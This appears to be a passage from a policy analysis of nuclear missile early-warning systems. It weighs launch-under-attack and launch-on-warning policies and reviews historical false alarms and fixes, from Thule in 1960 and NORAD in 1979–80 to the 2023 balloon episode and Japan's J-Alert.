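Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, developed a method to compare four policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. Their model includes the sensors, communication links and computers, the steps for authorising a launch, and what they call a "very crude" analysis of which US forces would survive. For each policy, it calculates the probabilities of an accidental nuclear strike and of being unable to respond to a real attack, because the command system has failed or the attack has destroyed part of the force.

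The four policies can be compared much as operating points can. Waiting for impact gives excellent protection against a mistaken launch, because an electronic false alarm does not cause an explosion. But the weapons, the leaders and the communications between them must then survive the attack. An earlier launch depends less on their survival and more on the accuracy of the warning. Paté-Cornell and Neu examined how the probabilities of the two kinds of failure changed when a country moved away from launch on impact, and concluded that the method clarified some of the issues. Someone must still compare the two kinds of failure to choose a policy.

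Marsh's 1985 model calculates only the risk of a mistaken launch. It divides a missile's flight into first detection, second detection, assessment by officers, the president's decision and impact. It assumes that communications work until the missiles land, leaving out sabotage and human errors that disrupt them. The model produced the average times to a mistaken launch reported earlier, about 19,500 years for launch under attack and as little as one year for launch on warning. The one-year figure is a lower limit, because the false alarm would have to last long enough to persuade the president.

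That figure is also hard to reconcile with the thesis's own definitions. Marsh says that a launch on warning requires the sensor site to confirm the threat, but none of the six false alarms behind the rate met that condition, because the sites reported no threat in every case. If there were no qualifying false alarms in NORAD's seven years of data, then by the rule of three the true rate could be from zero to about one every two or three years. Launch on warning may still be very dangerous, but these data do not show that it would put a president in that position every year.

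Marsh also applied the method to missiles launched from nearby submarines. Their shorter flight leaves only nine minutes for a second false alarm, so the average wait rises to about 58,400 years. Launch under attack therefore looks three times safer against submarines than against intercontinental missiles, but the shorter flight also leaves less time to confirm a real attack. On Marsh's estimates, the president would have at most two and a half minutes to respond.

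Barrett and colleagues later built on this work with a model that treats the choice between launch under attack and launch on warning as a choice of how much evidence to require. They assume that the United States and Russia use the stricter policy in calm periods and the looser one in a crisis. Their median estimate of the yearly probability of a war caused by mistaken warning was 0.009 and the mean was 0.02, with a 90% range from 0.0002 to 0.07.

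About half of the mean risk came from crises, although the model's inputs imply that the two countries would spend an average of only about 14 hours a year in one. This is partly because the model assumes a looser standard during crises, and the result also depends on guesses about how leaders would behave. Barrett and colleagues had no examples of a president or Russian leader launching in response to a false alarm, so they began by treating every probability of launch as equally likely, then adjusted for the cases in which no launch occurred. After *n* such cases, this method gives an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2), so six cases without a launch would give an estimate of one in eight.

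### For and against launching under attack

The main argument for being able to launch under attack is deterrence. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* (2021) quotes Robert Scher, an assistant defense secretary under President Obama, who said that the option makes it harder for an enemy to be confident of destroying US missiles on the ground. The Heritage Foundation argues that if the data are unclear, the president can instead wait for the attack to land and retaliate with the surviving weapons. It adds that a real attack would probably follow rising tension or fighting, which would give the president other evidence to consider.

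*Launch Under Attack*, a War on the Rocks article by Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp of MIT, argues that the United States does not need the option of launching its missiles while under attack. They simulated Russian attacks on 400 US missile silos, running each of four scenarios 10,000 times. With one Russian warhead aimed at each silo, about 205 US missiles survived. With all of Russia's deployed ballistic missiles aimed at the silos, about 102 survived. The simulation favoured the attacker by assuming that every Russian missile worked and no explosion disrupted another warhead. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines.

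Montoya and Kemp then compared the surviving missiles with the targets left for them. They estimated that if the United States launched all 400 missiles before the attack landed, it would use about 300 against Russian nuclear forces, leaving 100 for other targets. After the largest Russian attack, most of those nuclear targets would be empty, and about 102 US missiles would remain for other targets. The United States would therefore lose very little by waiting. The comparison is less clear for smaller attacks, because more US missiles would survive but there would also be more Russian targets left to hit.

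The simulation covers silos but not the president or the communications needed to send an order. Marsh warned that submarines near the coast could strike Washington and the command posts first, paralysing US forces before the larger attack arrived. *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2018) summarises a more reassuring conclusion, that enough of the command system would survive for "self-directed" forces to retaliate, even if late. But letting forces direct themselves is an extreme form of delegation. Someone who wants the president to control retaliation may therefore see an early launch as a way to keep that control, although it leaves the president less time to think.

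Montoya and Kemp reply that an early launch would not save American lives, because the incoming warheads would still land. They also argue that the president would retaliate after a real attack anyway, so the option to launch early makes a launch more likely only when the alarm is false. This objection would be strong if a potential attacker also believed that retaliation was certain, but Scher's argument is about an attacker who doubts it.

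A rough calculation shows how much depends on deterrence. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and being able to launch early raises the country's chance of being able to respond by 20 percentage points. Early launch then prevents 0.0002 unanswered attacks a year. Marsh's estimate for launch under attack implies about 0.00005 accidental launches a year, so early launch reduces expected harm if an accidental war is less than about four times as bad as an unanswered attack. If surviving silos and submarines reduce the benefit to one percentage point, early launch reduces expected harm only if an unanswered attack is more than about five times as bad as an accidental war.

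If having the option also deterred one attack in ten, it would prevent another 0.0001 attacks a year, twice the assumed number of accidental launches. Nobody has measured this effect. The accident rate is also uncertain, because it depends on Marsh's assumption that false alarms are independent. The same James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies paper cites Carter for a 1987 warning that the system "may defeat itself" if that assumption fails.

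Detection by two sensors can also lead to a false warning of attack, because the sensors cannot tell whether a missile's warhead is armed. In January 1984, a fault in a US Minuteman missile's guidance computer made the missile appear to be preparing to launch by itself. Security forces parked a truck on the silo as a precaution. If such a missile did launch, the other side's satellites and radars would both detect it, so requiring two kinds of sensor would not reveal that nobody had ordered an attack.

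Some former commanders also oppose launch under attack. Montoya and Kemp name three generals who led Strategic Command and later urged the United States to give it up. Admiral Charles Richard, a later commander, rejected the claim that US missiles are on a hair trigger. This disagreement among people with the same experience supports the claim that military expertise does not settle the question. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US policy, kept the ability to launch during an attack but said the country does not rely on it for a credible response.

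Falcone and colleagues argue that merely having the option puts pressure on a president to hurry. They favour "decide under attack", a proposal by James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD. The president would order a delayed attack, which forces could carry out even if the president died, and could cancel it if the warning proved false. Because the president could reverse the decision for a time, the threshold for making it could be lower.

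The proposal depends on the cancellation getting through. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might create a convincing false alarm and then disrupt communications, but they reply that the ordinary alternatives would still be intact after a false warning. If a president gave such an order in error once every 50 years and 1 cancellation in 100 failed, the average wait for an accidental attack would be 5,000 years. If 1 in 10 failed, it would be 500 years. A lower warning threshold would therefore be justified only if the communications for cancelling an attack were extremely reliable.

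### Time, incentives and secrecy

Political leaders shouldn't set a threshold during an alarm, when time is short, but they can set one months earlier. This answers part of the most obvious objection to political control, which is that a president has too little time and knows too little about sensors. Leaders can also make more time available. In Barrett and colleagues' model, moving missile submarines far from the other country's coast cuts the median yearly risk from 0.009 to 0.005 if one country does it credibly, and to 0.003 if both do. Only political leaders could negotiate such a change, and no adjustment to a radar could achieve the same thing.

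Leaders' lack of knowledge is harder to overcome. They could ask for a combination of error rates that no system can achieve, or approve a technical proposal without understanding its tradeoffs. A useful briefing would show several achievable options and the value judgment that each one implies. But the briefers may not know enough either. RAND found that the United States did not appear to have a method that it used consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Harold Brown's 1980 memoranda show that a defense secretary could explain warning failures to a president, but explaining a past failure is easier than predicting the effect of a new threshold.

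Political incentives could also distort the choice of threshold. A leader who fears looking weak might accept too many false alarms, and one embarrassed by a false alarm might raise the threshold too far. Falcone and colleagues mention the political consequences a president could face for indecision after a high-confidence warning. Leaders also answer mainly to their own citizens, although an accidental launch would kill people in other countries. Elections provide only weak accountability for a secret threshold, and they provide none if a nuclear war destroys the country.

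These problems weaken the argument from accountability, but engineers and commanders are less answerable to voters than political leaders are, and no more answerable to foreigners. Requiring leaders to approve written criteria in peacetime and give their reasons would make it harder to change a standard for short-term political gain. Leaders could still choose badly, but others could identify the decision and challenge it.

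Secrecy makes that challenge difficult. If an enemy knew the exact signal strength or number of missiles needed to trigger an alarm, it could design an attack to stay below the threshold. Barrett and colleagues suggest that governments may leave their launch policies uncertain to complicate an enemy's planning. They also modelled a proposal by the researcher Pavel Podvig that each country secretly lower its missiles' readiness part of the time. The median risk fell from 0.009 to 0.005 when both countries did so half the time, but the plan works only if neither side can tell when the other's missiles are ready.

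Political leaders can control the threshold without publishing such details. A president and a few legislators with security clearance could approve the values in secret, while the government published who had approved them and what kinds of evidence a launch required. A potential attacker needs to know some of this for deterrence to work. Marsh argued that the Soviet Union was less likely to attack if it knew that the US warning system was effective. Voters would have indirect control over the threshold at best, because they would have to trust the people who had seen the numbers.

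## What was changed after false alarms and missed objects, 1960 to 2023

Officials have rarely set a warning threshold from first principles. They have usually changed their systems after an embarrassing false alarm or, less often, after discovering that they had missed something. They tend to call these changes repairs, which suggests that nobody had to weigh false alarms against missed attacks. If so, most of the work belongs to engineers. But a change that prevents false alarms by making the system less likely to report a real attack requires a judgment that commanders and political leaders claim as theirs.

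### Moon echoes, vehicles and satellites

The first site of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, at Thule in Greenland, began initial operations on 1 October 1960. Four days later, the rising moon triggered alarm level five, then the highest, at NORAD. Thule's radars swept two fan-shaped beams across the sky, one above the other, and the computer calculated an object's path from where it crossed each beam. Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, an Air Defense Command study, says the moon entered the lower beam and then, 20 minutes later, the upper one. NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer had not predicted any impacts. The slow climb also made a missile unlikely, since planners expected one's entire flight from the Soviet Union to take only 33 to 46 minutes.

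The Air Force had required the system to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but the moon posed a different problem because its echoes return so late. An echo from 2,500 nautical miles, the radar's estimated range, returns in about 0.03 seconds, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. A radar that transmits many pulses a second will have sent dozens more by then. It may match the old echo with a recent pulse and so report the moon as a nearby object.

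Accounts of the remedy differ. Ray, who drew on the final programme report, describes a permanent fix that kept the moon's echoes out of the computer, but not how the equipment identified them. If it rejected echoes by their long delay, it would not have affected the detection of missiles, because no missile is a quarter of a million miles away. If it ignored the moon's part of the sky, it could have hidden a missile for the few seconds the missile took to cross that area.

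Electrical interference at the site caused the next false alarms. Some came from vehicles driving near the radar reflectors, and others from signal generators that technicians used to maintain the receivers. The site allowed only vehicles with suppression kits near the reflectors and confined the generators to shielded rooms. These repairs reduced the noise without changing the threshold.

Satellites were harder to deal with because they are real objects moving about as fast as a missile. By 1961 satellites and their fragments were setting off alarms in both beams at Thule and at the second site in Clear, Alaska. In July both sites received a filter that stopped satellite data from generating alarms. Ray does not explain how it worked, so it is uncertain whether the filter could have hidden an orbital weapon, a warhead that enters orbit and later brakes to fall on its target.

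Whether the filter would have hidden an orbital weapon depends on how it identified satellites. If it discarded only objects that matched a catalogue of known orbits, a newly launched weapon would still have raised an alarm, but one that had already circled the Earth several times might have been catalogued as a satellite and discarded. If the filter discarded any object whose path did not meet the ground, it would have hidden an orbital weapon even on its first pass, until the weapon fired its braking rocket minutes before impact.

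No such weapon was in service in 1961, so the filter did little harm at first. Later in the decade the Soviet Union developed one, the fractional orbital bombardment system. It could approach from the south, where these north-facing radars did not scan, so the filter would not have been the main gap in American coverage. Still, the filter could become more harmful as Soviet weapons changed, even if it stayed the same, and engineers would have needed intelligence about those weapons to notice.

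Ray does not say who approved the fixes. The contractor, RCA, ran the site until January 1962, so its engineers probably designed at least some of them. Civilians in the Pentagon had already made a larger decision about false alarms by capping spending at $822.7 million. The original plan gave Thule three tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but under the cap the site had none when the moon rose. The first was not finished until July 1961. The Secretary of Defense's office also refused a request for a radar to cover a low-altitude gap between Greenland and England. In 1963 the secretary authorised $28 million of the $43 million the Air Force wanted for protection against jamming. These decisions determined which ROC curve the engineers had to work with, and in the last two the civilians accepted a higher risk of missing an attack.

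### An unexplained track off Oregon

At about 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile towards a point 150 nautical miles off the coast. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the conference call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have called a higher-level conference that included Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered doing so but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

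The officer had in effect applied a stricter threshold than the written one. That avoided a larger false alarm, but in a real attack, waiting for the impact time to pass would confirm the warning too late to be useful. Odom had been wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

Hart and Goldwater's Senate report and GAO's 1981 report both attributed the October 1979 alarm to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Two days after the alarm, however, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that the cause was still undetermined and that further investigation had made a falling Soviet space object look less probable. The radar's software was also supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. Later work may have settled the matter, but neither report gives the evidence. GAO's report is also inconsistent about the Mount Hebo radar. Its list of incidents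 links the radar to the October alarm and attributes the alarm of 15 March 1980 to Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands, but the next page attributes the March alarm to Mount Hebo.

The Air Force replaced the Mount Hebo radar with a Pave Paws radar in California, as it had already planned. But engineers did not know why the old radar had falsely reported a missile, so they could not rule out the same error in the new one.

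Most false indications ended at a much earlier stage. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 on possible threats in 1979, then 2,159 and 69 in the first half of 1980. Only 147 of these 3,850 display conferences concerned possible threats, and only four events in those eighteen months led to threat assessment conferences. Brown's memorandum of 7 June supports the figure of four over GAO's five, because Brown placed the previous day's alarm at the level of a display conference.

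### Test data on the live display

The alarm of 9 November 1979, when simulated attack data reached NORAD's live display, led to a more expensive repair. Brown told Carter, in an account forwarded by Odom, that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute. For example, NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles that no radar had detected. The officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), ten fighters had taken off by then, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board.

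NORAD first banned connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination. It then built a separate $16 million test centre in Colorado Springs, which began operating in September 1980. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm but had not received the money.

Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that investigators had failed to reproduce the fault in four months. They could not tell whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Separating the test system from the live one was a sensible response to that uncertainty, because it keeps test data off the live display whatever the cause. It also leaves the chance of detecting a missile unchanged. The main new risk is that the test system differs slightly from the live one, so that a software error passes the tests and appears only in service.

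Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, sent Carter a message of concern after the American press reported the alarm, and the State Department briefed NATO allies. The US replied that Brezhnev's message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Soviet worry was reasonable and warned against complacency about false alerts.

Brzezinski may also have come close to waking the president. In a memoir that the National Security Archive quotes, former CIA director Robert Gates says Odom phoned Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Odom called a third time to cancel the warning, a minute before Brzezinski intended to phone Carter. The archive dates the calls to November 1979, but the hour better fits the alarm of 3 June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington.

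### A wrong digit in a routine message

The chip that caused the false alarms of June 1980 had also malfunctioned briefly on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. After the longer alarm on 3 June, NORAD added a program to recognise the error, but the program failed to stop it when it recurred on 6 June. Hart and Goldwater explain that NORAD was then running its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The attempt succeeded, but SAC was still receiving the output, so the bomber crews ran to their aircraft again.

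The Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), an August memorandum from Brown to Carter, identified three causes: the failed circuit, weak error checks, and NORAD's inability to see what it was sending to other command posts. Brown thought that correcting any one of them beforehand would have prevented the alarms or ended them sooner. NORAD could not quickly replace the system's 552 broadly similar circuit boards, so the software had to catch their errors.

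To test its lines, NORAD had been sending the other command posts a continuous message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In standard computer codes, 0 and 2 differ by one bit, so a single wrong bit could turn a line test into a report of an attack.

Simple error checks often use a parity digit, which records whether the number of 1s in a message is odd or even. If one parity digit covered the whole missile count, it would catch a change from 000 to 200 but miss a change from 000 to 220, because the two errors cancel out. NORAD's computers also removed and restored their simple checks as messages passed through, which left gaps in the checking. Brown told Carter that even continuous simple checks would probably let some false messages through if the same fault recurred.

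The remedy was a cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by an agreed number using a special form of arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainders differ. With a 16-bit remainder, only about one in 65,000 long, random errors would pass. The sender must attach the remainder before the message reaches any device that might corrupt it, or a false message will receive a valid remainder.

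NORAD made other changes at about the same time, and some could slow down a real warning:

| Change | What it was meant to prevent | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| A different format for line tests | A wrong digit turning a test into an attack report | Almost nothing |
| Cyclic redundancy check | Corrupted messages reaching a display | A delay if a real warning is corrupted and NORAD must send it again |
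| Alarms on NORAD's outgoing lines | False warnings leaving NORAD unnoticed | Some staff attention |
| Permanent telephone link between command posts | Confusion when displays disagree | Little, unless officers wait for everyone to agree |
| Release of outgoing warnings by NORAD's commander | Automatic transmission of false warnings | Delay, or silence if the commander cannot act |

Installing the cyclic check also kept NORAD's main warning computer out of full operation for another three months. The backup computer lacked some of the displays officers used to assess an attack in detail, according to the Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June. Brown judged the delay essential. The United States therefore accepted less detailed information about any real attack during those months in order to reduce false alarms.

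Display conferences on possible threats rose from 69 in the first half of 1980 to 80 in the second. The second figure is Marsh's total for the year minus the first-half count. The repairs did not change the sensors, so the sensors continued to cause alarms.

### When to start the bombers' engines

SAC's new instruction to its duty officers changed the threshold. Brown (1980) explained the old rule to Carter in *False Missile Alerts* on 13 June 1980. SAC had once kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air. Better warning had since allowed it to keep them on the ground, but their alert status then had to rise on any warning, however unlikely the warning might later prove. Ending the airborne patrols was therefore part of the reason for the frequent engine starts.

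By October, the duty officer "under most conditions" first had to check NORAD's data against data directly from the sensors. SAC received reports directly from the satellites and the Pave Paws radars, so it had two separate calculations of any submarine attack. The radars in Greenland, Alaska and England reported only to NORAD, so if NORAD's data showed intercontinental missiles, SAC could check whether the satellites had detected them but could not check those radars' own reports.

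The comparison takes time. If it took 30 seconds, that would be about 5% of the flight time of a missile from a nearby submarine. Officers might also hesitate if one source was silent because of a fault or an attack on the sensors. Hart and Goldwater did not list the exceptions implied by "under most conditions". They praised the controllers for recognising the false data in June, then asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data.

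Differences between the computers added to this risk. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985) testified for GAO that NORAD and the other command posts still did not process data identically and could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980, but about half the differences remained five years later. Separate programs help catch faults, because an error in one may be absent from the other, but they also make conflicting displays more likely during a real attack.

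SAC's change was probably still worthwhile. It guarded against alarms like those of June but added a short delay and some risk of hesitation. Its value depended on how many bombers could still escape after the delay, which SAC was well placed to estimate.

The available documents do not show who ordered the change. On 12 June the operations director of the Joint Chiefs' staff sent several commands a message clarifying the interim warning procedures, and a conference call with the command posts followed the next day. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memorandum by Assistant Secretary Gerald Dinneen, records that he attended by invitation. Military officers evidently ran the process while a civilian observed. The version of the memorandum declassified in January 2025 still withholds the procedures, so it does not show whether SAC's new rule was among them.

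### What Carter was told

Carter received prompt and fairly frank reports. When he asked about the alarm of 3 June, Brzezinski (1980) replied in *Missile Warning Incident* that the two computer systems were connected, but that what had put the false information on the display was still unknown. Brzezinski added that William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, would lead a panel of experts in a review of the whole system.

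Carter asked about the fault, and Brown's memoranda were mostly about it too. In June Brown wrote that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and promised Carter that repeated false alarms would not cause anyone to ignore a real one. Brown was therefore considering both false alarms and missed attacks, but in the published memoranda he did not ask the president to choose between the two risks or say how much delay a new safeguard might add. He reported what the Pentagon had done or was about to do. He also wanted to be "brutally honest internally" while making the repairs with as little publicity as possible.

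White House staff had no settled view of how far the president should be involved. Soon after the June alarms, Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission, arguing that the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to review the problems alone. By 17 July, Odom (1980), in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War*, opposed a White House study. He argued that the Pentagon had already done one, that another would cause Carter political trouble, and that the matter was now "in the Pentagon where it belongs". In both memoranda, Odom weighed public reaction alongside safety. Political leaders who want to avoid blame for false alarms thus have a reason to leave the thresholds to others.

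In the first memorandum, Odom also wanted US forces to be able to survive a large attack and respond at a time of the president's choosing, rather than within "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". Such forces would have reduced the harm from a late or missed warning and so made a stricter threshold easier to accept. NORAD's engineers and duty officers had no authority to make that kind of change.

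### Whether the organisations learned

According to the National Security Archive's summary of *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrongly loaded tape for false warnings that were symptoms of deeper problems in the design of the command system. Sagan treats the warnings as "normal accidents", failures that arise when parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresaw. If so, repairing the part that failed does little to prevent the next accident, which will start somewhere else. Sagan also argues that officials persuaded themselves the system was foolproof, and that the same alarms could have had worse results during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

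In March 1980 Hartinger assured the Air Force that stringent safeguards would prevent a repeat of the November 1979 false alarm. The safeguards did not cover chip failures, and on 3 June, less than three months later, a failed chip caused NORAD to send out false warnings. NORAD's quick fix failed three days later.

But the organisations did learn some things. NORAD launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980. "Foolproof" is also the wrong word for what Brown told President Carter. He warned in July that another, unrelated malfunction might someday cause a false alert, and in August that such a large and complex system was unlikely ever to be free of failures. Brown placed more trust in the people who checked the computers, and Sagan's criticism applies better to that trust.

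Hart and Goldwater thought the record justified that trust. They concluded that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war in June, because people had recognised the errors. But Bowsher later told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". There were too few incidents to settle the disagreement. Officers contained all six notable false alarms between October 1979 and June 1980. Even if those alarms were independent and typical, the record would be consistent, at the 95% level, with up to a 39% chance that officers would fail to contain the next one. None happened during a direct military confrontation between the superpowers, so they are also a poor guide to how officers would behave in one.

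The speed of different repairs suggests that organisations respond faster to false alarms than to possible misses. NORAD had a new test centre working within eleven months of the November alarm. In the same period its computers lacked an uninterruptible power supply, so a failure of commercial power could shut them down for five or six minutes. A submarine-launched missile could complete about half its flight in that time. Critics had raised the problem in the late 1970s, but it had not caused a false alarm, and the money came only in the 1983 budget. Bowsher expected the work to finish in November 1985.

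### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre near Moscow, reported it as a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation for the alarm is that sunlight reflected off high cloud towards a satellite.

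Accounts of the remedy differ. The journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov for the *Washington Post* in 1999, reported that programmers rewrote the software that was supposed to filter out such reflections. According to other accounts, the Soviet Union began checking the reports against a satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above one point on the equator and views the launch sites from a different angle.

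If a rewritten filter discarded more bright signals, it might also discard a real launch near sunlit cloud. A second satellite could reduce false alarms with less risk of a miss, because sunlight is unlikely to glint towards both satellites at once, while both should see a rocket's flame. The Soviet Union may well have both rewritten the filter and used a second satellite.

The Soviet evidence is much weaker than the evidence for NORAD. The alarm became public only in the 1990s, mainly through the recollections of Petrov and a retired Soviet general, Yuri Votintsev. Historians have no Soviet documents comparable to Brown's memoranda or GAO's audits that would show who approved the changes, whether political leaders knew of them, or how they affected the chance of missing an attack.

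### Slow objects over North America, 2023

In February 2023 NORAD loosened its filters because it had missed earlier Chinese balloons. A Chinese balloon had just crossed Alaska, western Canada and the contiguous United States before an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. Two days later General Glen VanHerck, NORAD's commander, told reporters that NORAD had failed to detect the earlier balloons, which intelligence agencies had identified afterwards. NORAD thus had a list of real misses, which missile-warning officers have never had.

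At a briefing on 12 February, VanHerck said that radars use "velocity gates" to discard slow objects, which would otherwise clutter the screens. NORAD had adjusted some of the gates to see smaller objects better. The radar engineers at Barter Island had tested the same kind of setting in 1990, and birds reappeared when they lowered it from 90 knots to 60. Balloons drift with the wind, which makes them difficult for such filters. If a gate measures speed towards or away from the radar, a balloon moving at 80 knots, at 60 degrees to the radar's line of sight, registers at only 40 knots.

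American fighters shot down three more objects, off northern Alaska on 10 February, over Yukon in Canada on 11 February and over Lake Huron on 12 February. On 16 February President Biden said that they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or research institutions. He also said that there was no evidence of a sudden increase in objects in the sky, and that NORAD was seeing more of them partly because of more sensitive radar settings.

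The three objects were not strictly false alarms, because they were real and NORAD did not report them as an attack. They show how a looser filter can flag harmless objects when these greatly outnumber threatening ones. The US National Weather Service alone releases about 180 balloons a day. If only one in 10,000 drifted like an intruder, NORAD would have a new suspicious object about every eight weeks.

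The radar change only partly explains the shootdowns, because the threshold for action had apparently fallen too. The first balloon flew for a week after NORAD detected it, while each of the later objects was shot down after about a day. Officials said the later objects flew low enough to endanger civil aircraft. They were also acting after intense public criticism for letting the first balloon cross the country.

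VanHerck described the new gates as NORAD's own adjustment, and public statements do not mention any political approval for them. Biden authorised the shootdowns, and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, also authorised the one over Yukon. A military command had therefore changed which objects the leaders heard about, and the leaders decided what to do about each one. Biden then ordered new rules for responding to unidentified objects and kept them classified to avoid helping an enemy evade US defences.

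## Whether political leaders can hold the decision in practice

No president could approve every change to a warning system's settings. NORAD adjusted its radar gates within days in 2023, and automatic radar thresholds change on every scan. Political control can work only if leaders set something that changes less often, such as a limit on error rates or a rule about when one sensor is enough, and other people adjust the settings to comply with it.

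### What is public about US approval

SI 534-16, Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, is subordinate to other documents. According to Hayes, it implements National Security Presidential Directive 28 and cites an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, CJCSI 6210.02B, on the architecture of the warning system. Strategic Command's Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office makes sure that warning units comply with the Chairman's instruction and with the Unified Command Plan, in which the president assigns missions to each command. It does so by using operations review boards and configuration control boards to keep "strict control" of the system's design and procedures.

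A president has approved the general mission, and boards of specialists control the details. The public record does not show who sits on the boards, or how large a change in false alarms or misses they would have to refer to someone more senior. The published requirement that strategic warning be accurate sets no error rate, so a board could approve a change that doubled the number of false alarms and still call the system accurate. Unless the classified standards set numerical limits, the board would not have to take that change to the president.

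Some changes would need approval from above Strategic Command. It cannot take the assessment of attacks on North America away from NORAD, because that role rests on the president's plan and an agreement with Canada. It presumably cannot relax the Joint Chiefs' standards either. It is less clear whether Strategic Command could change the requirement for two types of sensor on its own. SI 534-16 defines warning coverage as the ability to detect missiles with both infrared and radar, and Strategic Command wrote that definition itself. But it is not publicly known whether a higher authority also requires both.

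An older directive, U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), shows in more detail how staff handled changes to theatre warning. Crews recognised missiles partly by profiles of how each type should look to the sensors. The command's Space Enhancement Division handled proposed changes to these profiles through a Profile Working Group, and had to do so quickly because the threat kept changing. The division also decided which missile types crews should report and reviewed the directive itself. No civilian leader had a part in any of these steps. The passage on checking reports before release is redacted after the words "goal of", and the missing text may be a target error rate.

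A change of wording can also shift the balance between false alarms and misses. In 2004 the directive defined a false report as a report of an event that did not meet the release criteria *and* did not occur. In the 2011 version, *or* had replaced *and*. It therefore became an error to report a real launch that narrowly failed the criteria, which gave crews a reason to hold back when in doubt. The drafters may only have meant to tidy the sentence. No public document shows who approved the change or whether anyone considered its effect on missed launches.

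The rules on approval were clearest for planned outages. A crew commander needed approval before any maintenance that would reduce a site's coverage, and had to check with the Missile Warning Center 30 minutes and five minutes beforehand. But if a fault was producing false reports, the crew could switch off the site's reporting, including any real warnings, until someone fixed the problem.

The 2004 directive already divided the work, in one respect, much as supporters of political control propose. A theatre commander who wanted closer satellite coverage was to specify the desired effect and let the units that ran the sensors choose the method. By December 2022 the U.S. Space Force (2022) had updated its directive for the warning units to match its own structure, so the boards of 2011 may now have different names and members.

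### Japan's public missile alerts

In Japan, senior politicians have had to defend alert criteria in public. J-Alert warns people of incoming missiles by phone, television and loudspeaker. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Japan to overhaul missile alert system after confusing mishaps* (2022), the defence ministry informs the Cabinet Secretariat, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, when it projects that a missile will land in or fly over Japan. The Cabinet Secretariat passes the warning to local governments through the Fire and Disaster Management Agency.

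On 4 October 2022 a North Korean missile flew over northern Japan. The Japan Times (2022) reported that the warning for Aomori prefecture went out at almost the moment the missile passed overhead, so people would have had almost no time to shelter. J-Alert also wrongly warned nine towns and villages on Tokyo's outlying islands. Hirokazu Matsuno, the chief cabinet secretary, apologised for the mistake the next day, according to Japan Today's *Japan apologizes for J-Alert malfunction after N. Korea launch*.

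A month later the system made the opposite error, warning central and northern Japan on 3 November of a missile that instead fell into the sea, as Arab News later recalled. *Instructions by the Prime Minister in Response to the Missile Launch* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2022), timed at 7.54 that morning, treated the flight over Japan as fact and ordered checks for damage along the missile's path.

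On 28 December the Cabinet Secretariat announced a new criterion for sending alerts (notice reproduced in Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, *北朝鮮による弾道ミサイル発射に係る全国瞬時警報システム（Ｊアラート）の改修の運用開始について*, 2023). The system had sent an alert only once the predicted landing area was fairly definite, but it would now send one as soon as there was "a certain probability" of danger. Officials estimated that this would have saved about a minute on 4 October. Because early predictions are more likely to shift, the system would also alert neighbouring prefectures from the start. Under that rule, Aomori would have received its October warning at the same time as Hokkaido.

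Both changes made late alerts less likely and unnecessary ones more likely, without making the predictions more accurate. The Cabinet Secretariat acknowledged this, saying it expected alerts to cover a wider area and asking for the public's understanding. Staff were already applying the criterion for earlier alerts by hand when the rewritten software, which added the neighbouring prefectures, went into use on 1 September 2023.

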